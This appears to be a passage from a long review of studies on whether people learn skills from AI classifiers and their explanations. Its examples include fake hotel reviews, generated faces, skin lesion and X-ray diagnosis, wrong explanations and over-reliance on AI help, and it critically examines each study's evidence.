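An experiment by Warren and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), also taught people to judge described cases. Participants learned to make predictions about blood alcohol by studying the answers of a program that used a standard formula. During training, some read counterfactual explanations of the answers, some read causal explanations, and a control group read neither. On new cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The order suggests that a comparison with a different outcome helps, but the differences are small. Because the correct answers came from the same formula, people who learned to predict the program also learned the subject, to the extent that the formula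 is accurate.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, extended the idea of contrast to chatbots. Each of their 85 participants used one of four versions of a chatbot to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One version answered normally, one taught through contrasts, one gave explanations in the voice of the student's future self, and one gave guided hints.

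People learned the most from the hints and the least from the ordinary chatbot, although the chatbot's users felt they had understood a lot. The contrastive version was not the best for learning or for how well people judged their own understanding. With about 21 people per version, the study is too small to rank the four precisely, and an open conversation is very different from a fixed explanation of one choice. Still, the success of the hints fits the meal experiments, in which people learned from the Meal Assistant only when it left the final step to them.

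## Spotting fake reviews and machine-made images

Some of the cues that classifiers use are valid but make no intuitive sense to people. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) built lessons from a classifier that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago".

The study used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the other half about stays they had only imagined. The classifier was trained on 80% of the reviews and correctly identified 86.3% of the rest as real or fake. People are generally poor at detecting deception, so they could learn from the classifier.

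Lai and colleagues distinguish between classifiers that emulate people, for example by recognising everyday objects, and classifiers that discover patterns people don't know. The distinction depends partly on the learner. A butterfly classifier emulates the experts who labelled its photographs, but a novice may not know the cues it uses.

### From word weights to a lesson

The classifier, a linear support vector machine, ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word:

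```
score = b + Σ_j w_j · x_j
```

Here *x_j* represents the occurrence of word *j*, *w_j* is the classifier's learned weight for that word, and *b* is a constant. The sign of the score determines the category. To explain a decision, the program highlights the ten words in the review with the largest weights. Red words indicate a fake, green words indicate a genuine review, and darker shades mean larger weights. In one fake review, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green words were "on", "that" and "very".

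In the example-based lessons, the learner judged ten reviews. After each answer, she saw the true category, the classifier's prediction and the highlights. One lesson used random reviews. The other two used algorithms that favour important words:

```
importance of word j:   I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)
SP-LIME:                maximise Σ_j I_j · [j is highlighted in a chosen review]
Spaced repetition:      maximise Σ_j I_j · [j is highlighted in two chosen reviews

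at least three places apart]
```

*W_ij* is the importance of word *j* in review *i*, or zero if the word isn't highlighted there. Each term in square brackets equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose "Chicago" is highlighted only in the second and fourth reviews of a lesson. SP-LIME counts the word as covered, but spaced repetition would require it to be highlighted again in the fifth review or later.

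A fourth lesson consisted of six guidelines, without examples, that Lai and colleagues paraphrased from earlier papers on classifiers of this kind. According to the guidelines, fake reviews contain more superlatives and focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones are more specific about the space, with words like "small" and "bathroom". The fifth lesson combined the guidelines with the spaced examples.

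### Why "Chicago" is hard to learn

People who review a stay they only imagined tend to name the city instead of specific places. Highlighting the city's name doesn't explain this, much as MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them. "Chicago suggests a fake" is easy to put into words, unlike the best strategy for some of the striped discs, but a learner who isn't told the reason can only memorise the rule.

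Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud. All 12 who had studied examples were confused about why the program had highlighted particular words. Seven of them resorted to memorising or matching words, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Others made up their own theories, such as that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines.

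Memorising a few words can't reproduce the classifier's accuracy, which comes from adding up many weights. A learner who doesn't know the reason for a cue also can't tell when it will fail. In a review of a New York hotel, a comparison with Chicago could be the kind of specific detail a real guest would give. All the test's reviews were about the same 20 hotels, so it couldn't reveal this mistake. Similarly, a test with grasses in their usual surroundings couldn't reveal that a learner was relying on the background.

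### Scores with and without highlights

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 crowd workers each, 80 per condition. Everyone judged 20 new reviews at the end.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Help during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of five lessons, or none | None | About 60% after a lesson, lower without one |
| 2 | The help during the test, after the combined lesson | From none to highlights, prediction and guidelines | About 60% without help, above 70% with coloured highlights |
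| 3 | The source of the highlights, and whether there was a lesson | Highlights for everyone | About 70% after a lesson |

In the first experiment, where people took the test unaided, all five lessons led to higher scores than no lesson, but the difference was significant only for random examples (p = 0.007) and for guidelines alone (p = 0.018). If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, the reported statistics imply an average gain of roughly six points. The lessons did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no sign that choosing the examples by algorithm helped.

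The highlights may not have caused the gain from the examples. Learners were also told whether their answers were right on ten reviews, while the control group had no practice, and no group got this feedback without the highlights. The guidelines are clearer evidence that an explanation can help, because people who read them saw no practice reviews or answers. But the guidelines aren't a program's explanation of its own decisions, because researchers wrote them after studying what classifiers had learned.

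People's opinions were again a poor guide to how well the lessons worked. About 90% of those who had the combined lesson called it useful, significantly more than for random examples, but its advantage over no lesson was only borderline significant (p = 0.10).

In the second experiment, highlighting the important words in a single colour, without showing whether each suggested a fake or a genuine review, brought no significant improvement. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to above 70%, and adding the classifier's prediction brought no significant further gain. The colours probably gave most of the prediction away. In the fake review quoted above, seven of the ten highlighted words were red, so a person could guess the classifier's answer by counting the words in each colour. The extra ten points are therefore assisted accuracy.

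#### A simple model and a deep one

The third experiment compared the simple classifier with BERT, a deep language model that sorted 90.9% of the reviews correctly. BERT has no fixed weight for each word, so Lai and colleagues derived its highlights in two ways. One used attention, a measure of how strongly the network draws on each word, which doesn't show which category the word favours. The other used LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum of words to approximate BERT's behaviour on one review and close variants of it. LIME's weights do show which category each word favours, so the words can be coloured red and green.

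People did best with the simple classifier's highlights, worse with LIME's and worst with attention, although BERT was more accurate than the simple classifier. This may be because the simple classifier gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, while LIME's weight for a word can change from one review to the next. Lessons improved scores with all three kinds of highlight. But everyone had highlights on the screen during the test, so the experiment shows which explanations are easier to use but doesn't show which ones teach more.

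### Cues in generated faces

Detectors of generated images can rely on high-frequency detail, meaning variation between neighbouring pixels that is too fine for people to notice. A heatmap for such a detector may mark a patch of skin that looks normal. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) compared these heatmaps with those of a detector that didn't use this detail, and 69 of 84 people found the second detector's heatmaps closer to their own idea of why an image was fake. Afterwards, 73.2% felt they had become better at recognising fakes, but the survey didn't test whether they had.

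*AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) also compared 16 explanation methods with the responses of 100 people. An explanation that matches people's responses is easier to follow, but it may teach them little, which is why Chang and colleagues removed what novices already notice from their bird highlights.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written text that gives specific evidence for its verdict, and suggests that users could learn from the detector to recognise such text themselves. The training experiments below used labels or human advice instead of a detector's explanations, so they are better seen as baselines for such explanations to beat.

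#### Learning from labelled examples

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) provides a baseline for text, in which the only feedback was whether an answer was correct. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, saw pairs of texts and decided which one GPT-4o had written. They started with wrong ideas about how rigid and how readable AI text would be. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback largely corrected this and taught people to tell the texts apart.

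*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, a 2026 study by Dawel, George and colleagues, added a hint about what to look at. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, describes the training. Each of 45 people rated about 100 faces for symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were generated, but not how the six qualities differed between generated and real faces.

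Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People can judge these qualities reliably, but they often misread them and suspect faces that look a bit odd. As with "Chicago", people can see the cue but wouldn't guess what it means.

On new sets of three faces, where guessing would give 33%, people picked out the generated face 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the cause of the improvement. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that a Canadian team repeated the training and raised accuracy by nearly 30% in under an hour.

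This is a large gain on an unaided test, but the control study doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Seeing 100 labelled faces alone might have taught people nearly as much. Testing this would require a group that saw the labels without rating anything.

#### More skill or more suspicion

Advice about visible flaws has had weaker effects. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people given more intensive training caught more fakes but also rejected more real faces, as a learner who becomes suspicious of everything would, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, those given a short training session scored only 2.79 points higher than a control group and also became worse at recognising real faces.

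In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used two tests to separate skill at spotting generated faces from a general suspicion of faces. Super-recognisers are people with exceptional face recognition skills. The training took about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and included a practice round in which people were told whether their answers were correct. The trained and untrained groups were different people. In one test, people judged single faces. In the other, they saw a real and a generated face side by side and picked the generated one, so general suspicion couldn't help.

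| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people, share of single fakes caught | 31% | 51% |
| Typical people, correct on pairs | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, share of single fakes caught | 41% | 64% |
| Super-recognisers, correct on pairs | 54% | 64% |

After training, typical people caught 20 percentage points more of the fakes shown singly, but improved by only six points on pairs. Part of the larger gain arose because untrained people tended to answer "real" and trained people did not. Even after training, typical people did no better than guessing on either test. Before training, they had scored below chance because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones.

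A longer lesson produced the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts before and after an expert spent 30 minutes pointing out flaws in generated images. The slides marked the flawed regions and explained what was wrong, for example with a hand, a shadow or some lettering. Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other first, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the result.

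The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72% after the lesson (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). It rose by 14.2 points on real images, which implies a gain of about 4 points on generated ones. The analysts had apparently become less suspicious of real photographs. Because all of them took the lesson, some or all of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images.

### When the generator changes

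Dawel and colleagues used faces from only one generator, StyleGAN3. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Many popular image generators, including Midjourney, are diffusion models, and their pictures may have different flaws.

Kamali and colleagues summarise research in which detectors trained on GAN images often missed images from newer diffusion models. Someone who learned her cues from such a detector's heatmaps would probably miss many of the same images, because she would look for marks that the newer images don't have.

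People's own cues may also become less useful. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which super-recognisers did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2. Their own untrained super-recognisers performed at chance on faces from StyleGAN3, and they attribute this to the faces being more realistic. The two experiments used different people and different pictures, so the comparison is loose. Faces from a newer generator aren't always harder to spot. Kamali and colleagues describe another set of faces in which those from StyleGAN3 had more obvious flaws than those from StyleGAN2.

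Dawel and colleagues think overall impressions may stay useful longer than particular flaws because generators have a built-in tendency towards the average. This is plausible for a program that produces faces at random, but many newer generators follow written instructions, so a user could ask for a lopsided, scowling face. The direct test would be to train people on one generator's faces and test them on another's. MacLaurin says Dawel's group still needs to find out whether its training carries over in this way.

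## Skin lesions, X-rays and eye scans: training medical readers

Signs of a disease should stay useful for longer than the flaws of one image generator, so it may be worth teaching doctors a sign that they tend to overlook but a classifier uses. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) used heatmaps to find such a sign and taught it to medical students.

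### A clue in the surrounding skin

The researchers had trained a convolutional network to sort magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories. In an earlier study, they had found that AI outperformed experts partly because people often misdiagnosed one category, pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long-term sun damage.

To see what the network was using, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap for every image in the training collection. They also had an outline of each lesion, so they could compare the heatmap's brightness on the lesion with its brightness on the skin around it:

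```
background ratio = average brightness outside the lesion / average brightness inside it
```

The ratio averaged 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted other categories, so the surrounding skin counted for more than usual, though still less than the lesion.

The researchers used medical knowledge to identify which feature of the skin mattered, because the heatmaps didn't show it. The skin around an actinic keratosis always shows chronic sun damage, while other lesions can also grow on undamaged skin. The researchers suspected that people miss this clue because they look only at the lesion.

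They tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students who had never learned to detect skin cancer. The students heard a 30-minute introductory lecture, then diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer then told them about the sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they diagnosed the same 25 images again. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses. The paper doesn't give the middle row, but it follows approximately from the other two.

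| Images | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actinic keratoses | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| 19 other lesions | about 62% | about 63% |
| All 25 | 55.2% | 59.1% |

The study had no control group that repeated the test without the clue, but the 19 other lesions serve as a partial control. If students had improved just from seeing the images a second time, their scores on these lesions should have risen too, but they barely did.

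The students may also have become more inclined to answer "actinic keratosis" whatever lesion they saw, as some people become more inclined to call any face a fake after training. That would have lowered their scores on the other lesions. Their average score on those lesions didn't fall, but a small loss of this kind could have cancelled out a small gain from practice.

The test may still overstate how useful the clue would be in a clinic. Actinic keratoses made up 24% of the test but only 3% of the 1,412 lesions used in another part of the study. When a disease is that rare, even a slight tendency to overdiagnose it produces many false alarms. The students also took the second test straight after hearing the clue, so the scores don't show whether they would remember it on another day or apply it to new patients. A better test would give half the students this clue and the other half an equally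 true clue about a different lesion, then show everyone new images.

### From heatmap to lesson

The researchers interpreted the heatmaps, found a sensible reason for the pattern and gave it to the students in one sentence, without showing them a heatmap. In the retinal scan experiment described earlier, crowd workers saw the heatmaps and had to work out what the bright regions meant. A medical student who saw a heatmap that highlighted the area around a lesion might reasonably have concluded that the program was using the wrong part of the image.

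A bright background in one heatmap could be an accident, but a higher average background brightness across a whole category suggests that the network relies on the background to recognise that category.

Tschandl and colleagues used the medical explanation to help judge whether to teach the cue. They point out that a network's reliance on the background isn't always a mistake. Sun damage is a cause of actinic keratosis, so the link should hold in photographs taken anywhere, unlike the link between wild rye and green surroundings. The cue is most useful for ruling the diagnosis out. If sun damage is always present, undamaged skin is strong evidence against an actinic keratosis, while damaged skin only makes one more likely.

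Although sun damage is a plausible explanation, the network might have responded to something else in the surrounding skin. The researchers describe no experiment that changed the skin but not the lesion. This uncertainty matters less for teaching students than for understanding the network, because the clue is medically sound either way.

MedUni Vienna's press release, *Study illustrates huge potential of human-artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine*, describes the students as learning from "AI-generated concepts". That gives the network too much credit, because it produced the pattern of brightness but people came up with the concept of sun damage.

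Making a lesson this way therefore requires someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a good reason. It would have been little use for the simulated black holes, because astronomers had no established description of the difference. It also helps to start with a category on which the classifier does better than people, but classifiers don't have that advantage everywhere. According to Dermatology Times, a 2026 study by Anriot and colleagues suggests that experienced dermatologists are still the most accurate at diagnosing complex and atypical lesions.

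### Explanations on the doctor's screen

Most medical studies of explanations show them to doctors during diagnosis and measure assisted accuracy. Tschandl and colleagues did this too, in a larger part of their study. When 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and over time they tended to ignore the images.

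Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested marks on the image instead. They gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with written advice that included a diagnosis. Some of the X-rays also had an annotation showing where the condition was visible. Some of the physicians were radiologists, and the rest were doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who get less training in reading X-rays. The researchers told them that the advice came from an AI or from a human radiologist.

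Annotations raised the non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66% (p = 0.042). The radiologists' gain of 3.41% was not significant (p = 0.12). This doesn't establish that annotations help non-specialists more, because the two gains differ by about 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 judging by the p-values.

The advice was always correct, so a physician who copied it would have got every diagnosis right. Annotations may have helped people see the disease for themselves, or just made them more willing to accept the advice. An experiment with only correct advice can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither means that a physician would read the next X-ray better without advice.

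#### Fungal threads in the cornea

*The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with predictions alone. Fungal keratitis is an infection of the cornea, and its main sign under a special microscope is thin fungal threads called hyphae. Nine ophthalmologists judged whether 1,089 microscope images contained hyphae.

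The explanations included a Grad-CAM heatmap, which works much like the class activation maps in EXPLAIN but calculates each filter's weight differently:

```
α_k = average over the grid of ∂y/∂A_k
map = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)
```

Here *A_k* is the grid of responses from filter *k*, and *y* is the network's score for "hyphae present". The derivative measures how much the score would rise if the filter responded slightly more strongly at one position. The last step removes negative values, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of hyphae. The heatmap is too coarse to show a thin thread, so Xu and colleagues added a second map, made by multiplying the heatmap by a finer one that shows which individual pixels matter.

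Each ophthalmologist read a third of the images without help, a third with the network's probabilities, and a third with the probabilities and both maps. The table shows their accuracy.

| Readers | No AI | Probabilities | Probabilities and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Three competent readers | 91.0% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Three novices | 80.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

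The novices gained 8.3 points from the probabilities and another 1.7 from the maps. Xu and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors more than predictions alone do, but their p-values for accuracy compare each kind of help only with no AI. With three novices, the 1.7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The network alone was right 96.5% of the time, more often than novices were on average with either kind of help, so copying its answers could account for all of their improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the maps also helped readers catch false alarms, because in those cases the maps marked nothing meaningful. But the study didn't test whether novices became better at finding hyphae without the maps.

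A larger skin cancer study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), also found a small benefit from explanations. It too measured assisted accuracy. A group of 51 dermatologists scored 77.8% with an AI's predictions and 81.0% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.018), but a second group of 25 showed no significant improvement. The benefit did not depend on experience, which is another reason not to assume explanations mainly help beginners.

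### Trainees who practised with AI

A study with "training" in its title may measure only assisted accuracy or something close to it. For example, in *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on demand and with AI built into the display.

The clearest test of learning comes from dentistry. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) taught students to identify decay between teeth on X-rays, since it is hard to see directly. The students graded its depth on a six-step scale from no decay to deep decay.

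After the students took a pre-test, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two hour-long lessons, which used the same teacher and the same 20 X-rays. In one lesson, the students saw each X-ray next to a copy on which commercial software had marked suspected decay in colour. The next day, everyone graded 60 tooth surfaces on 20 new X-rays without AI. The table shows the average number they graded correctly.

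| Lesson | Students | Pre-test | Unaided test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the software's marks | 41 | 30.00 | 27.71 | −2.29 |
| Without | 38 | 28.76 | 27.37 | −1.39 |

The marks made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in change runs from 5.0 fewer correct answers to 3.2 more, so it rules out an advantage of more than about five percentage points.

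Neither group improved, which suggests a problem with the lesson as a whole. The students had already completed a radiology course, so they may have had little to gain from one more hour. The marks may also have been wrong for the task, because they outlined suspected decay but did not grade its depth. A student could have learned where to look and still chosen the wrong grade.

Alkattan and colleagues see some benefit in the software because the students who used it finished the second test about three minutes faster than the other group, and because average grading error rose significantly only in the other group. Both results are weak evidence. The software group was already 2.6 minutes faster before the lesson, and the two groups sped up by about the same amount. Grading error rose in both groups, by 0.09 and 0.12 steps, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.66).

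Complete beginners may have more to gain. Alkattan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ayan and colleagues in which dental students with no radiology training detected decay more accurately after lessons with AI. But only one group received the AI-based instruction, so the extra teaching could explain the difference.

#### Rare birth defects and other diagnoses

Practice with AI might be most valuable for conditions that trainees rarely see. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied cleft lip and palate, which affect about one in 700 babies and are hard to recognise on prenatal ultrasound. They randomly assigned 24 trainees and junior radiologists to practise with or without an AI system.

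Each week for four weeks, everyone studied 20 cases and then took an exam of 300 cases, of which 200 were the same every week and 100 were new. The AI group's practice cases also showed the type of view, boxes around structures such as the upper lip, and the system's diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system helped people develop expertise. If nobody had the AI's help during the exams, the 100 new cases are the better measure of this, because people could have become familiar with the repeated ones.

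Even then, the boxes may not have helped, because the AI group could have learned from the system's highly accurate diagnoses alone. The boxes also explain less than they seem to, because they show where the anatomy is but not necessarily why the system reached its diagnosis.

Similar problems affect other trials. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 12 residents learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 out of 100, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. The 14-point lead over self-study is large enough to take seriously, but with about four people per group, the trial can't show whether the computer was as good as the expert. In a larger thyroid trial in the same review, AI-assisted training and specialty training both led to more accurate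 diagnoses than conventional training, so the extra attention to thyroid images may have mattered more than the AI.

The amount of practice also varies between trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, contrasts two experiments with medical students. AI-based training on 100 cases improved their recognition of hip fractures, while training on 15 chest X-rays gave no significant advantage. The review also attributes the difference partly to the programs, since looking for one type of fracture is easier than looking for many chest problems.

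In some training programmes, human experts supply the answers. Modern Retina (2025) describes a programme where junior ophthalmologists labelled 7,777 pairs of retinal images over five rounds, using software called a reading label system. Senior ophthalmologists checked the labels and gave the standard diagnoses. Any improvement between rounds could therefore come from those corrections or from practice, rather than from the software.

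### A trial that could isolate the explanation

None of these clinical trials shows that a classifier's explanation taught anyone to diagnose better. To test that, a trial would need a control group that sees only the true diagnoses, a second that also sees the classifier's predictions, and a third that sees both and the explanations. A fourth could see marks in random places, as in the warbler experiment. A fifth could get a sentence, like the clue about sun damage, that an expert had written after studying the heatmaps. Comparing the third and fifth groups would show whether people learn more from the explanation itself or from someone's interpretation of it.

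Studies have already used parts of this design. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 novices studied 3,000 ultrasound images labeled only "benign" or "malignant", the kind of practice the first control group would need. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, two groups of residents each had 90 minutes with the same instructor, and one group also discussed why an AI system gave different answers for two views of the same nodule. This discussion resembles Clancey's later idea of having students investigate where MYCIN fails.

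The main obstacle is probably recruiting enough trainees. In the dental experiment, the change in students' scores between the two tests had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If other trainees vary as much, a trial would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. A trial with three groups would therefore need more than 430 trainees, compared with 79 in the dental experiment and 24 in the one on clefts.

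## When explanations are wrong or learners lean on the machine

A trainee who practises with a classifier could end up worse at the task than one who practises alone. A wrong explanation may teach her a false rule. She may also rely on the classifier so much that she never develops the skill, or loses skill she already had. People in the wild bee and exercise studies relied too much on an answer while it was on the screen, but these two harms would remain after the trainee stopped using the classifier.

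### Right answer, wrong reason

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn false lessons. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a description of each style. They then sorted six photographs alone, twelve with whatever help their group received, and six new ones alone. They could reopen the descriptions while sorting the middle twelve.

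There were four groups of 40. One had no AI, one saw the AI's answer, and two saw the answer with either a correct or a wrong explanation. The AI's answers were always right. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote the explanations, and the researchers prompted it to produce ones that didn't match the answer for the last group. They judged each explanation by three criteria:

- It is coherent if the features it describes belong to the style that the AI named.
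- It is factually correct if those features accurately describe the building's true style.
- It is pertinent if the features are visible in the picture.

The wrong explanations failed the first two criteria but met the third, so a learner couldn't catch the mistake just by looking at the building.

Suppose a photograph shows an Art Deco building with zigzag ornaments and symmetrical rows of windows. The AI answers "Art Deco" and gives the rows of windows as the reason. The answer is right and the windows are there, but symmetrical rows are typical of Georgian buildings. A learner who believes the explanation may call the next Georgian house Art Deco.

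Telling her the correct answer would not expose this mistake, and it might make her trust the explanation more, because it would confirm that the AI was right. The explanation teaches her a wrong sign, which makes it more dangerous than the false story about bacteria eating glucose, which gave medical students a wrong reason for a sign that does point to bacterial meningitis.

#### What the wrong explanations did

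The table shows average scores. The last column grades people's own descriptions of the three styles, which they wrote at the end.

| Help with the middle photographs | Correct with help | Correct on the unaided test | Change since pre-test | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
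| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The results don't support Spitzer and colleagues' hypothesis that wrong explanations reduce procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task, which they measured with the unaided test. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of the gap also existed before the lesson. Subtracting the gains from the final scores gives pre-test averages of about 59% for the group with correct explanations and 52% for the group with wrong ones. Their gains differed by only 2.5 points, which is less than the value of one photograph on the test (almost 17 points).

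People improved by 11 points despite the wrong explanations, probably because they had also seen twelve correctly labelled photographs. Correct explanations helped no more than the answers alone, much as in the bee study.

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that wrong explanations impaired procedural knowledge. The drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended is weak evidence for this, because anyone who copies a perfect AI will score lower without it, whether or not they have learned anything false. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the group with wrong explanations, 22.5 in the group that saw only answers, and 20.0 in the group with correct explanations.

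The evidence of harm is stronger for the period when the help was on the screen. People shown wrong explanations sorted fewer buildings correctly than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021). The AI's answers were always right, so every error meant someone had rejected a correct answer.

The written descriptions are the best evidence that people learned something false. A language model graded them against the true characteristics of each style, and its grades agreed well with two human raters' grades. The group with wrong explanations scored lowest, significantly below the group that saw only answers (p = 0.046) but not significantly below the group with correct explanations (p = 0.10) or the group without AI (p = 0.24). People may have learned to recognise the styles from the labelled photographs while picking up wrong ideas about what defines them, which they could then pass on to others.

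People showed little sign of noticing anything wrong. They reported about as much trust in the AI with wrong explanations (47%) as with correct ones (49%). The experiment took only about 15 minutes, and in the last group every explanation was wrong. A real system would more likely mix good and bad explanations. That might make the bad ones harder to spot, but the good ones might also correct the false lessons.

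### Help that gives away part of the answer

Accurate help can also interfere with learning. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, studied this with logic puzzles in which people used a list of clues to put six objects in order. The puzzles required reasoning rather than recognition, and the help revealed the correct positions of some of the objects without explaining anything.

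The final sample was 132 people. They solved puzzles alone for at least 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with whatever help their group could request, then alone again. After every puzzle, they saw the correct solution. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

- 42 people had no AI.
- 47 people could ask for the position of one object (low-information help).
- 43 people could ask for the positions of three objects (high-information help).

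People could ask the simulated AI for help once per puzzle. Each request took 0.2 points off the one point they earned for a correct solution. The AI was always right, but it chose objects at random, so it sometimes revealed a position that the clues had already given away.

#### Heavy and light users

Wu and colleagues called people heavy users if they asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles. They matched each heavy or light user with someone who had never asked and whose speed and accuracy had been similar in the first phase. The table shows how they did in the last phase, without help.

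| | Objects placed correctly, out of six | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 24 heavy users | 4.15 | 116 seconds |
| Their matches | 4.99 | 78 seconds |
| 36 light users | 4.95 | no significant difference |
| Their matches | 4.61 | no significant difference |

Heavy users were significantly slower and less accurate than their matches (p < 0.01 for both). Light users were slightly more accurate than their matches, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

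Heavy use may have caused the weaker learning, because people who ask early get less practice in combining clues. But people chose how often to ask, and the heavy users might have learned less anyway. Someone who was tired, bored or stuck during the middle phase would have had more reason to ask, and matching on the first phase can't correct for that. The comparison group also included about 30 people who could have asked for help but never did, perhaps because they were doing well or enjoyed the challenge.

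Matching people on a short test has a further problem. In the high-information group, people with low first scores asked for help on 37% of the puzzles, and those with high first scores on 22%. If heavy users were generally weaker solvers, a low score probably reflected their ability fairly well. A non-user with the same low score was more likely to have scored below their ability by chance, and would tend to do better next time without having learned more. Part of the gap could therefore appear even if asking for help did no harm.

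#### One object or three

Comparisons between the three conditions are safer because assignment was random. Wu and colleagues measured skill as the number of correctly placed objects per minute. In the last phase, the group with low-information help did worse than the group without AI, though not significantly at the usual level (p = 0.08). The group with high-information help did about as well as the group without AI. While help was available, the high-information group had done somewhat better than the group without AI (p < 0.10), but the low-information group had not.

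Wu and colleagues suggest that learning one position interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. People in the low-information group were less accurate on puzzles where they asked for help than on the others. This might support the idea, but they may have asked for help on the harder puzzles.

High-information help may have widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. Among people with high first scores, those who had this help later placed 5.19 objects per minute, compared with 4.82 for those without AI. Among people with low first scores, the rates were 2.63 with the help and 3.36 without AI. The gap was 2.56 objects per minute with the help and 1.46 without AI. Judging by the reported p-values, the difference between these gaps is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

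The experiment gives little reason to think that access to informative help harms people on average. Heavy use is a warning sign, but the data can't show how much of the weaker learning it caused. A more direct test would randomly limit some people to a few requests and let others ask as often as they like.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors who already have a skill might lose it by relying on a machine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

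AI systems for this task draw a box around anything on the screen that may be a polyp. The box shows where to look but doesn't explain why the tissue is suspicious. Studies of these systems can therefore show what happens when people rely on a machine's answers, but not whether people learn from explanations.

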